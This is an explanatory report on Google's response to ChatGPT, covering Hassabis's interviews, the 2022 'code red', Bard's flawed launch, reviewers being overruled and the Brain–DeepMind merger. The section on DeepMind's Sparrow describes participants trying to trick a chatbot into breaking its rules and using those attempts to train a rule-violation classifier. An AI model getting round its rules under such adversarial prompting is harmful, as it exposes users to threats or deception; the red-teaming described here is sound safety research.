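# Google's response to ChatGPT and the reorganisation of Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis

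## Hassabis's account and the laboratories it describes

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory and the developer of Gemini, the AI models behind the company's chatbot of the same name. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a research team inside Google. The merger followed OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI was a much smaller American company, and its chatbot found a mass audience before Google had released one. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, ran the merged laboratory until August 2026. He then became chairman of the laboratory and chief scientist at Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's former chief technology officer, now runs it.

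Two long interviews with Hassabis came out on 7 April 2026, while he still held the post. Harry Stebbings, a British investor, asked him how the laboratory had caught up with its rivals, in the podcast episode *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (20VC, 2026). Cleo Abram, an American video journalist, asked him on her YouTube series *Huge Conversations* what the world had gained and lost since ChatGPT. Hassabis told Stebbings that speed was a reason for Google's recovery, but he told Abram that he would have preferred the field to move more slowly.

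### The laboratories before ChatGPT

Hassabis was a chess prodigy as a child, worked on computer games as a teenager and took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, when hardly any company worked on AI. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Hassabis defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Legg had extrapolated from growth in computing power and progress in algorithms, and the founders expected AGI to take about twenty years. Hassabis told Stebbings that they were "pretty much on track".

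DeepMind became known for deep reinforcement learning. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, takes actions and receives a score, and the training procedure shifts the numbers so that high-scoring actions become more likely. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, started from records of human games and added a search through possible continuations. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules. As Hassabis explained to Abram, it first played 100,000 more or less random games against itself. The researchers trained a second version on those games, a third on the second version's games, and so on, and after sixteen or seventeen rounds the program played better than the world champion. DeepMind then turned to science with AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Hassabis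 and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and published accounts put the price anywhere between $500 million and $650 million. Hassabis told Fortune in a February 2026 interview, *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*, that he and his colleagues knew they were in some ways underselling. He accepted because Google's computing power would bring AGI closer, and he told WSJ. Magazine in October 2026 that he did not regret it. The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* describes how Google then ran DeepMind as a separate company. Google also kept its own AI team.

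That team, Google Brain, started in 2011, and its work, such as speech recognition and translation, was closer to the company's products. In 2017 *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by researchers from Google Brain and Google Research, the company's wider research division, introduced the transformer. Earlier neural networks for text mostly read a sentence one word after another. A transformer processes a whole passage at once and computes, for each word, how relevant every other word is to it. Engineers can therefore spread the training over many chips and use far more text.

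Large language models grew out of this design. Such a model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Semafor notes that nearly every major model of this kind, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is based on the 2017 paper.

OpenAI did more than anyone else to show what the design could do at scale. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded the company in December 2015, partly because, according to Fortune, they feared that the DeepMind purchase would give Google a monopoly on AI. Hassabis said in the same interview that the AlphaGo match fired the "starting gun" for the modern AI era, including for OpenAI. The match took place three months after OpenAI was founded, so it cannot have prompted the founding, though it may have spurred the company on.

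A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), oversimplifies the years that followed by describing them as a contest between two routes to AGI, with DeepMind pursuing reinforcement learning, OpenAI pursuing language, and Hassabis inclined to think little of language models. DeepMind also trained language models before ChatGPT appeared. But what Hassabis told Abram partly supports the commentary. He said that he and his colleagues had thought language and abstraction would need "one or two or three more breakthroughs", but transformers with some reinforcement learning on top turned out to be enough.

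### How Hassabis says Google caught up

Stebbings said that DeepMind had become his first choice for researching new shows and asked what had changed in two or three years. Hassabis replied that Google and DeepMind had always had the "deepest and broadest research bench", so the company already had the ingredients of a leading model. He said Google then brought its talent together, "pushing in one direction", and combined its computing resources so that it could build a single model of the largest size instead of "two or three versions" in different parts of the company. The laboratory also added "relentless focus and pace", he said, and got back to the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models, and ahead of it "in many areas". Business Insider's headline, *Google DeepMind started moving faster by acting like a startup*, draws on his phrase "almost like a startup" but omits "almost".

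The most concrete of these links is the one about computing power, or compute. Elsewhere in the interview he explained that a laboratory needs compute for experiments as well as for training large models. A new algorithm that works in a small test may fail in the main system, so researchers have to try it at a reasonable scale first. "The cloud is our workbench," he said. So if one company runs two flagship projects, each trains a smaller model than a single project could, and each has less room to test ideas. Hassabis had already told Fortune that even Google did not have enough compute for two frontier projects.

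Some of the best-known phrases in Hassabis's account come from an earlier conversation, on the first episode of *The Tech Download*, a podcast from the American business broadcaster CNBC, in January 2026. He said that over two or three years the laboratory had needed to return to "our startup or entrepreneurial roots and be scrappier, be faster", and to "ship things really quickly". The Mainstream's *Demis Hassabis admits rivals scaled Google's AI breakthrough faster* reports that he was describing how Google had rebuilt its infrastructure so that new models reached its products sooner, in what he called a "ferocious competitive environment". He said that people with twenty or thirty years in the technology industry were telling him they had never seen a more intense one.

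He also said on that podcast that he spoke every day with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. The Mainstream's *DeepMind CEO reveals daily chats with Pichai and 10-hour meetings* gives a fuller version of the remark, in which he says they discuss strategy, where the technology should go and "what does the wider Google need". This was a large change in working life for a laboratory that had spent nine years at arm's length from Google.

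The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* later credited these January remarks to the April interview with Stebbings, where they do not occur. The error makes his account look like a new disclosure, but by April Hassabis had been giving versions of it for at least three months. He also reused the word "ferocious", describing a "ferocious, intense competition" to the Financial Times, as The Ticker reported.

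In the CNBC version, Hassabis also made an admission that he did not repeat to Stebbings. He said Google had invented the transformer but had "maybe" been "a little bit slow to commercialise it and scale it", which OpenAI and others had done very well. Without this admission, the April account explains Google's recovery but gives almost no reason why Google needed one. If Google already had the researchers, the ideas and the chips by 2022, it lacked the organisation or the will to use them, and its management was responsible for that.

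A second difficulty is that Hassabis's two explanations for the recovery involve opposite strengths. Pooled compute is an advantage of size. Alphabet's capital spending came to $91.4 billion in 2025, by The Next Web's figures, which no startup could fund from its own revenue. Scrappiness is an advantage that small firms usually claim over large ones. Both may have helped, but Hassabis did not indicate how much each contributed, and he was describing the results of his own management.

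### The race he says he did not want

Abram reminded Hassabis that he had told the Guardian in August 2025 that, if he had had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer", done more things like AlphaFold and "maybe cured cancer or something like that". The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022* quotes the remark in full. Abram then asked what had been gained and lost in the change since ChatGPT.

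In reply, Hassabis said he would have preferred the best scientists to work together on the last stages of AGI, making sure they understood each step before taking the next. He compared this to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that some two dozen states fund jointly. He thought this approach might take a decade or even two longer, which he considered reasonable given the stakes. Meanwhile, the public could benefit from narrow systems like AlphaFold, each built for one purpose, which researchers would use to look for medicines, materials and sources of energy. In the interview with Stebbings, he gave AGI a "very good chance" of arriving within five years. On those estimates, the slower route would have delayed it until the 2040s or just after.

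By Hassabis's account, a technical surprise and a commercial one prevented this. Language proved easier than expected. Google and the other leading laboratories were "playing around" with the same techniques, and "we had sort of fairly equivalent systems at the time", but OpenAI scaled its system up and released it. He gave OpenAI credit for that ("fair play"), and added that it had regarded ChatGPT as a research experiment and had not foreseen its success. He thought developers everywhere were too close to the technology. They knew that it made things up, and didn't see that people would still find it useful for summarising or brainstorming.

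The Times of India reported this as a claim that every major laboratory had something like ChatGPT and lacked only "nerve". Hassabis was more guarded. He said "sort of fairly equivalent", which hedges twice, and his "we" could mean Google alone or the leading laboratories together. Whether Google had an equivalent depends on how ChatGPT compared with LaMDA, the conversational model Google had built but not broadly released, and his recollection more than three years later cannot settle that.

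He added that ChatGPT's success had left everyone "locked into" a "ferocious commercial pressure race", intensified by rivalry between the United States and China. He spent about as long on the benefits as on the costs. Progress is much faster, he said, which helps the beneficial uses of AI. The public can use systems perhaps three to six months behind those in the laboratories. Society can adjust to AI gradually instead of facing the shock of AGI arriving suddenly. And no developer fully understands a system until millions of people have tried it, however good the internal testing.

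The last of these is a serious objection to his own plan. If only mass use exposes the flaws of a general-purpose system, a closed scientific effort would have lacked important evidence about safety and would have discovered some failures only when it released a more powerful system. A defender could answer that a CERN-like body might run large trials without a commercial market, and that its members could stop when they found something alarming, which competitors find hard to do. Hassabis did not argue the point either way. He called himself a "pragmatic engineer" who had to deal with the world as he found it.

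The plan for a slow, joint effort could also work only if no capable outsider went ahead alone, and by Hassabis's own account several laboratories already had the techniques by 2022. He described the plan as something he had hoped for twenty or thirty years earlier, and did not say that anyone could have arranged it at the time.

Hassabis's two verdicts on Google's caution are harder to reconcile. On CNBC, he described Google's slowness to turn the transformer into products as a shortcoming that the merged laboratory had since corrected. In the Guardian and with Abram, he said he had wanted to keep the technology in the laboratory. He could hold both views, since the first concerns what Google needed once the race had begun and the second concerns what is good for the world. But Hassabis did not run Google's consumer products in 2022, so his preference is not evidence of why other executives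 held back a chatbot then.

### The 90% claim

The first step in Hassabis's account is that Google already had the ingredients. He based this on an estimate, telling Stebbings that "about 90% of the breakthroughs that underpin the modern AI industry" came from Google Brain, Google Research or DeepMind. He gave AlphaGo, reinforcement learning and transformers as examples, and limited the claim to "the last decade plus". Two months earlier he had put it differently to Fortune, saying that about 90% of the modern AI industry was built on technology or discoveries from Google Brain or DeepMind.

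These are separate claims, and the February one is much easier to defend. If nearly every large language model is a transformer, then most of the industry depends on at least one Google discovery. The April claim concerns the share of all the important discoveries, and checking it would require a list of them. Hassabis gave examples but no such list in either interview, and he did not say what qualifies as a breakthrough or how he would divide the credit for joint work. His figure is an estimate, which he introduced both times with "I think" or "I would say".

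The examples are strong. The transformer is probably the most consequential design in current AI, and DeepMind did more than any other group to show that deep reinforcement learning could master hard problems. But any reasonable list would also include several results from elsewhere.

The oldest is from 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to label photographs. Each program could offer five labels per picture. Theirs failed to include the right one 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The margin persuaded much of the field to take up deep neural networks, the technology on which everything on Hassabis's own list depends. The three did this work at Toronto before they joined Google, which soon afterwards bought their newly formed company for $44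 million in an auction in which DeepMind had bid $10 million, according to Huxiu.

OpenAI's GPT series is a less clear case. The first GPT model, in 2018, was a transformer that learned to predict text from a large collection of books and was then adapted to particular tasks with a little extra training. GPT-3, in 2020, was more than a thousand times larger and could often do a new task without extra training after seeing a few examples in the user's request. If only new designs count as breakthroughs, OpenAI merely enlarged a Google invention, the transformer. But that definition excludes the discovery that enlargement worked so well, which seems an odd omission given what the modern AI industry sells.

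OpenAI and DeepMind jointly produced *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues. The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second network to predict those choices and used its predictions as the score for reinforcement learning. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula, from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn its text predictors into ChatGPT. The Next Web lists early work on learning from human feedback among the achievements that support Hassabis's figure, but at least half the credit for this paper belongs to OpenAI, his main competitor.

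If the Toronto result and the GPT series are credited to others, the human-preferences paper is split evenly, and everything else is credited to Google's groups, the list would need twenty-five entries, twenty-two and a half of them Google's, for Google's share to reach 90%. But the transformer itself drew on work done elsewhere. It uses a form of attention, the weighing of words against one another, that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced for translation in 2014. It also uses the shortcut connections between layers with which a team at Microsoft made very deep networks trainable in 2015. Counting small steps lowers Google's share and counting only the most famous results raises it, which is why The Next Web calls the proportion "a matter of interpretation". Most ways of counting would support the claim that Google's groups made more of the central discoveries than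 any other organisation, but not the 90% figure.

Hassabis also based a forecast on the number. He told Stebbings that because Google's groups had made the past breakthroughs, he "would back us" to make any that AGI still requires, such as systems that keep learning after training. This forecast is less well supported than the history, because researchers can change employers. Sutskever helped produce the Toronto result, joined Google through the auction, turned down an approach from Hassabis, and became chief scientist of OpenAI, where he bet on the transformer, which Google had invented.

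## The code red of December 2022 and the launch of Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". People could type a request in ordinary language, get a finished answer and then ask for changes. More than a million people tried it within a week. Carpenter (2022), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*, listed computer code, college-level essays and a piano piece in the style of Mozart among the things it could produce.

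Google's leaders had not treated OpenAI as a main competitor, at least in public. When an interviewer asked Pichai in September 2022 who Google's rivals were, he named large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook. Newton and Roose reminded him of this in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), an episode of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*. Pichai answered that Google had followed OpenAI's earlier models and knew how good its staff were, since some had come from Google, but that he had not expected the public to like ChatGPT so much.

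### Why a chatbot threatened a search company

Google auctions advertising space on its results pages, and an advertiser usually pays only when somebody clicks. A person who searches for travel insurance sees paid links above the ordinary ones, but if a chatbot recommends a policy, that person may never open a results page. Grant and Metz (2022), in *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business*, gave this as a reason Google might not want to replace search with a chatbot, since advertising had brought in more than 80% of its revenue in 2021. Search alone earned $149 billion of Alphabet's total of about $258 billion that year.

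Chatbots also cost more to run. A search engine looks up pages in an index built in advance, while a large language model makes billions of calculations for every word it writes. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with such a model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Analysts at Morgan Stanley estimated that an ordinary search cost about a fifth of a cent and that Google handled 3.3 trillion searches a year. At that volume, Google earned very roughly four and a half cents per search. A tenfold rise would take the cost from about 4% of that income to more than 40%, even if people clicked on as many advertisements as before.

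The danger to Google was easy to overstate, because many searches carry no advertising and Google loses little when a chatbot answers them. Its search revenue rose to about $175 billion in 2023. But in December 2022 its executives had seen only a few weeks of ChatGPT's growth. One of them told the Times that the response was make or break for the company, a remark that Hemmadi (2022) repeated in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*.

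### The emergency programme

On 21 December, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Grant and Metz reported in the Times that Google's management had declared a "code red", which they compared to pulling the fire alarm. They wrote that Pichai had taken part in a series of meetings on AI strategy and had "upended the work of numerous groups inside the company". According to Li's summary, *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, staff from research, Trust and Safety (which deals with abuse and harmful content) and other departments were to work on AI prototypes and products until a conference in May.

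Google also planned products other than chatbots, including tools for making images and a version of LaMDA, its unreleased conversational model, that other companies could rent. It was considering limiting its prototypes to 500,000 users. It might also apply lower safety standards to some of them and warn users that these could produce false or offensive statements, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022).

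Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given up their daily roles in 2019 and had mostly left the company to Pichai since then. In December he invited them back for several meetings with executives. They reviewed the AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to put chatbot features into search, according to a second Times report, which the Deccan Herald reprinted. The report came out on 20 January 2023, the day Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts. Brin later worked on Gemini almost daily.

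The same report gave the most detailed account of Google's planned releases. A slide presentation listed more than 20 new products for 2023 and a demonstration of a search engine with chatbot features. The products included an image editor called Image Generation Studio, a tool for trying on clothes while shopping, a green-screen feature for YouTube and software to help programmers write code for Android phones. Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, had reviewed many of these plans less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Teams could hardly have started that many products in two weeks, so much of the list must have been under way before the code red, which probably changed the order and speed of the work more than its content.

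The slides also show how Google planned to trade off safety against speed. For the search demonstration, the priorities were to get facts right, ensure safety and remove misinformation. Google set a lower standard for the other products, where it would try to limit hateful, dangerous or false output, for example by blocking certain words, without promising to prevent it. The company named copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks.

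In March, Bloomberg's *Google's Plan to Catch ChatGPT Is to Stuff AI Into Everything* (2023) reported an order that every Google product with more than a billion users must include generative AI (software that produces text, images or video) within months. Some former employees compared this to Google+, the social network that the company had pushed into all its products from 2011 and later closed for consumers. "We're throwing spaghetti at the wall," one employee said. A Google spokesperson rejected the comparison and said instead that the company encouraged staff to test its AI tools, and that only those on relevant projects spent extra time on AI.

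The evidence for the order is thin. Bloomberg attributed it to one unnamed person, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* cited "sources" in the plural when it retold the story. Google added generative AI to Gmail, Docs and search in the following months, which is consistent with an order but also with ordinary product planning in response to ChatGPT.

### Whether Pichai declared a code red

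The two Times reports differ on who declared the code red. In December, Grant and Metz attributed it to Google's "management", and in January the paper wrote that Pichai himself had declared it. Neither report cites a source for its attribution, though both document much of what happened around the declaration. The December report relied on a memo and an audio recording for the reshuffling of teams. The January report relied on the slides and two unnamed people for the product plans, and on two people with knowledge of the meetings for the founders' return.

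On *Hard Fork* in March 2023, Casey Newton asked Pichai what a code red was and how life at Google had changed after he declared one. Pichai laughed and said, "I did not issue a code red." He said he was asking teams to move with urgency, and that other people had "probably sent emails saying there is a code red" to get things done, which he was not quibbling with.

Some evidence supports this version. CNBC reported on 31 January 2023, citing internal documents and unnamed sources, that Atlas, a project in Google's cloud unit, was a "code red" effort to respond to ChatGPT, so the phrase was in use inside the company for at least one unit's project. Google also had a habit of raising such alarms, and they did not have to come from top executives. Emails disclosed in the US government's antitrust case against the company show that managers in search and advertising worked under a "code yellow"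 in early 2019, when search revenue was falling short of its targets.

Pichai spoke about the period again in October 2025 at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* presents his remarks as confirming the pressure behind the code red, but the words it quotes are less dramatic. Pichai gave OpenAI credit for being first and said that, "contrary to what people outside felt", he had been excited because he "knew the window had shifted". He did not take back his denial in the quoted remarks, and he had already called it an exciting moment in 2023.

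Google clearly had an emergency programme, led by Pichai, and some people at Google called it a code red. No published document shows him giving an order in those words, but his denial was only about the wording. On the same podcast, he confirmed most of the substance: the urgency, the redirected effort and his calls to Page and Brin. The label is still used, and Goldman (2025) recalled Google's code red when OpenAI's chief executive declared one in December 2025.

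The extent of the emergency is less certain, and nobody has published figures that would settle it. Newton had heard that many employees' promotions and bonuses now depended on goals related to AI, and Bloomberg's sources expected the same for at least some staff. Google's spokesperson said most employees had not changed what they worked on.

### LaMDA, Sparrow and the claim of equivalent systems

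Hassabis recalled that the leading laboratories had "sort of fairly equivalent systems". His claim is easier to check than the story of the code red, because Google and DeepMind both published papers on their conversational models before ChatGPT appeared.

Google had been working on chatbots for several years. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, helped build a chatbot called Meena, which Google described in January 2020. Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2023 that the two men pressed for a public release and that executives refused, saying the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Pichai asked them to stay but did not promise a release. They left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

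LaMDA grew out of the same work. Pichai showed it to the public in May 2021 by having it speak as the planet Pluto. *LaMDA* (2022), by Romal Thoppilan and colleagues at Google, explains how it worked. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and learned from text rich in dialogue. Paid workers then rated whether its replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and whether known sources supported their factual claims. Further training on these ratings taught the model to score its own drafts. It wrote several replies, dropped those with a poor safety score and gave the user the best of the rest. It could also consult a search system, a calculator and a translator before it answered. The researchers found that these methods helped a great deal, but that LaMDA still did worse than people on safety and factual support.

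From August 2022, Google let a small number of outsiders try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only in narrow exercises, such as a conversation that had to stay on the subject of dogs. Most people who had heard of LaMDA knew it through Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed that summer that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him.

DeepMind's chatbot, Sparrow, was closer to ChatGPT in method. Amelia Glaese and colleagues described it in September 2022 in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on human preferences, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. They also gave it 23 rules, including rules against making threats and pretending to be human. Some participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule, and the researchers used these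 attempts to train a separate network to predict rule-breaking, which gave them another way to score Sparrow's answers.

Sparrow could also search Google and show the passage it had based an answer on, which ChatGPT could not do at launch. When people asked it factual questions, they judged its answers plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. Participants who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Sparrow performed respectably on these measures, but only participants in DeepMind's studies had talked to it.

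Google had a larger model as well. PaLM, which it announced in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and could write code and solve arithmetic problems. In October, Google researchers reported that a version trained further to follow instructions scored about 75% on a widely used set of multiple-choice exams. For that score, the model worked through each question several times and gave its most common answer. OpenAI later reported that GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, scored 70% without this method. These results suggest that Google's best language model was no weaker than OpenAI's, although they are not strictly comparable.

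The published record supports Hassabis if he meant models and techniques, but not if he meant something that Google could have released the same week. To turn a model into a product, a company has to train it to handle whatever strangers ask, filter its output, run it cheaply for millions of people at once and correct faults as they appear. LaMDA's designers had aimed at good conversation, while people used ChatGPT to get work done. Pichai made a similar distinction on *Hard Fork*, saying that OpenAI deserved credit for finding a product people wanted and that he would not underestimate the engineering this took. At Dreamforce he said that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that the version it had in 2022 still had technical problems to fix.

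### Why Google held back

Executives mostly attributed Google's caution to the risk of factual errors, which could damage a company people rely on for facts. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff at a December 2022 meeting that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a startup and therefore had to move more conservatively, CNBC reported at the time. Pichai used the same phrase at Dreamforce almost three years later. Bloomberg explained that a chatbot made the problem worse because its single answer seems to come from the company itself, whereas a list of links sends the reader to somebody else's page.

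Recent experience at Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed this. In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists. Researchers quickly got it to write convincing nonsense with invented references, and Meta took the public demonstration down after three days. ChatGPT also invented references, but its users mostly forgave it. OpenAI had less of a reputation to lose and presented ChatGPT as an experiment, but Meta had also offered Galactica as research, so calling the product experimental cannot alone explain the different reactions.

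Google also had an obvious financial reason to wait. Kevin Roose called this the innovator's dilemma, the difficulty an established firm has in adopting a technology that may undercut its main business. Grant and Metz suggested much the same. The motive is plausible, but journalists inferred it, and no published document shows an executive holding LaMDA back to protect search advertising. When Roose asked whether safety or the state of the product had kept Google's chatbot from coming out in 2022, Pichai said, "It's tough to say." Google may well have had several reasons, and before ChatGPT succeeded it had no need to rank them because they all favoured waiting.

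Hassabis was cautious too. In January 2023 he told Time magazine that DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow, a trial with invited users, some time that year. He wanted it to have features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing its sources, and thought it right to be careful. The trial never took place. Hassabis later claimed that he would have kept the technology in the laboratory. The interview is better evidence for that claim than anything he said in 2026, because he gave it before he had any reason to defend a record in consumer products. DeepMind was free to decide differently from Google's product teams, but it made much the same choice.

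He told Abram that developers were too close to the flaws. Pichai also gave a similar explanation independently in 2023, telling Newton and Roose that Google had perhaps looked more at "all the areas where it goes wrong", while users saw the potential.

### Bard's announcement and the telescope error

By late January 2023, Google employees were testing a LaMDA-based chatbot called Apprentice Bard. The LaMDA team was told in an internal memo to prioritise a response to ChatGPT over other projects. Google would not confirm that a public product was coming. In a statement published by Fortune (2023) on 1 February, spokesperson Lily Lin said only that the company continued to test its technology "to make sure it's helpful and safe".

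Pichai announced Bard five days later, in a blog post and on Twitter. His message, which the Latin Times reproduced, called Bard an "experimental conversational" service powered by LaMDA. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had planned an event for the next day, 7 February, where it presented a version of its Bing search engine with an OpenAI model built in. Google held an event in Paris on 8 February.

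The announcement came with a short animation in which a user asked Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard's list included the claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers pointed out that this was wrong. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile had photographed such a planet in 2004, seventeen years before the Webb telescope was launched. Reuters reported the mistake shortly before the Paris event.

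Alphabet's shares closed 7.7% lower that day, which took about $100 billion off its market value. The false statement about astronomy is unlikely to account for the whole fall. Investors had just watched Microsoft's presentation, and Google had said little at its Paris event about when it would release a comparable product. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, found errors in Bing's demonstration too, including misreported figures from the clothing company Gap's financial results. Microsoft's shares did not fall comparably, apparently because investors thought Google had more to lose.

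The mistake confirmed the fear that Google's executives had given as their reason for waiting. It also reflected badly on the people who prepared the launch, because they had chosen the example and could have checked it with an ordinary search. Google said the episode showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with outside testers.

Employees questioned Pichai about Bard's launch at a company meeting on 2 March, and CNBC obtained a recording. One called the demonstration "demoralizing" and asked what had really happened, and another described the launch as "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", according to Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*. Pichai disputed this, saying Google had worked on AI for a long time. A third employee asked why search, which is about finding true information, should be the first big use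 for a model that is good at sounding human and bad at facts. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that "Bard is not search" and called it a creative companion, but conceded that Google could not stop people from using it like search.

### The limited opening and the overruled reviewers

Google opened Bard on 21 March 2023 to people in the United States and Britain who had joined a waiting list. A button marked "Google It" sent users to ordinary search. The reception was lukewarm, and many people who tried both found ChatGPT better. Pichai told Newton and Roose that he was not surprised, because Google had deliberately used a small, efficient version of LaMDA. He compared this to putting "a souped-up Civic" into a race with more powerful cars. He said he did not want to release a more capable model until the company was sure it could handle it well, and that a version based on PaLM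 would follow soon.

This explanation is believable, and a small model was also cheaper to run. But it means Google still had no public product to match ChatGPT almost four months after ChatGPT's release. Bard did not officially support writing code until April, although that was one of the first things people had done with ChatGPT.

The Bard team worked faster than usual for Google. The Information reported that legal reviews of new features could start and end within a day, and that features that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. It said the pace startled some staff and invigorated others. Newton asked Pichai about a reported "green lane" for quicker approval of AI products. Pichai said the aim was to remove the bottlenecks of a large company and that the commitment to safety was "unwavering".

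In April, Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in the New York Times that two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop Bard's release because they believed it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their risk assessment recommended against an imminent launch. Jen Gennai, the director of the group responsible for such reviews, then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks, according to people familiar with the process.

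Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg followed with a longer account, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. They also reported that Gennai had overruled her reviewers. Employees who tested Bard before the launch had called it "a pathological liar" in internal discussions. One wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another that its scuba diving answers could cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee asked the company not to launch Bard, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

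Gennai disputed the reporters' interpretation, though she did not deny having changed the document. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether it should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from research, product and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and warnings to users. Her account leaves open whether those leaders saw the reviewers' recommendation against launching, which, according to the Times, she had removed.

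## The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

Google launched Bard on a small version of LaMDA, although two separate Google laboratories had built stronger models. Google Brain and others in Google Research had made PaLM. DeepMind had made Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and the smaller Chinchilla. Each laboratory wrote its own training code, had its own share of Google's chips and chose which model to train next.

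### The cost of building everything twice

In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They had trained more than 400 models of different sizes to find the best way to use a fixed amount of compute. They concluded that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, with about twenty tokens (words or parts of words) for each parameter. Most large models of the time, including Gopher, had far too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. The team's model, Chinchilla, used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text, and did better on nearly every test.

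Google announced PaLM within a week of that paper. PaLM had been trained on 780 billion tokens, fewer than one and a half per parameter. Under DeepMind's rule, the same compute would have trained a model of roughly 150 billion parameters on three trillion tokens. PaLM used about four times as much compute as Chinchilla and scored 69% on a widely used set of multiple-choice exams, compared with Chinchilla's 67.5%. Its lead was larger on some other tests. Google had trained PaLM before DeepMind published, so nobody had ignored a known result, but a single laboratory might well have known the result before committing to its largest training run.

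The DeepMind paper also lets a reader estimate what a divided budget costs. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The researchers estimated a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, as

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

No model can reach a loss below 1.69, because ordinary text is never fully predictable. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 1.2 × 10^24 calculations. It can train one model with 100 billion parameters on two trillion tokens and reach a loss of about 1.91. If two laboratories split the computing power evenly, each can train a model with about 71 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly the size of Chinchilla, and reach a loss of about 1.94. The avoidable part of the loss, above 1.69, is then 11% larger, and the company has two models that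 can do much the same things.

An 11% difference is real but modest, and it would hardly have justified a merger if Google's competitors had not been growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about eight times as much compute for GPT-4, released in March 2023, as Google had used for PaLM. Hassabis told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2024, in the episode *Demis Hassabis*, that a tenfold increase was probably the most a developer should attempt from one generation to the next, because the training recipe needs adjusting at each new size. A laboratory with only half of Google's chips would have needed about twice as long to make such an increase.

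Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, reached a similar conclusion. In a 2026 interview, published by The Transcript Desk as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, he recalled writing a half-page memo that called it "silly" to fragment the company's efforts. He complained that the best ideas were in research teams that weren't really collaborating, and that the teams were also dividing up the compute. Oriol Vinyals, who led work on general-purpose models at DeepMind, gave another reason to combine efforts. Google's products already used many separate machine-learning models, and he expected one much larger model to do better than most of them.

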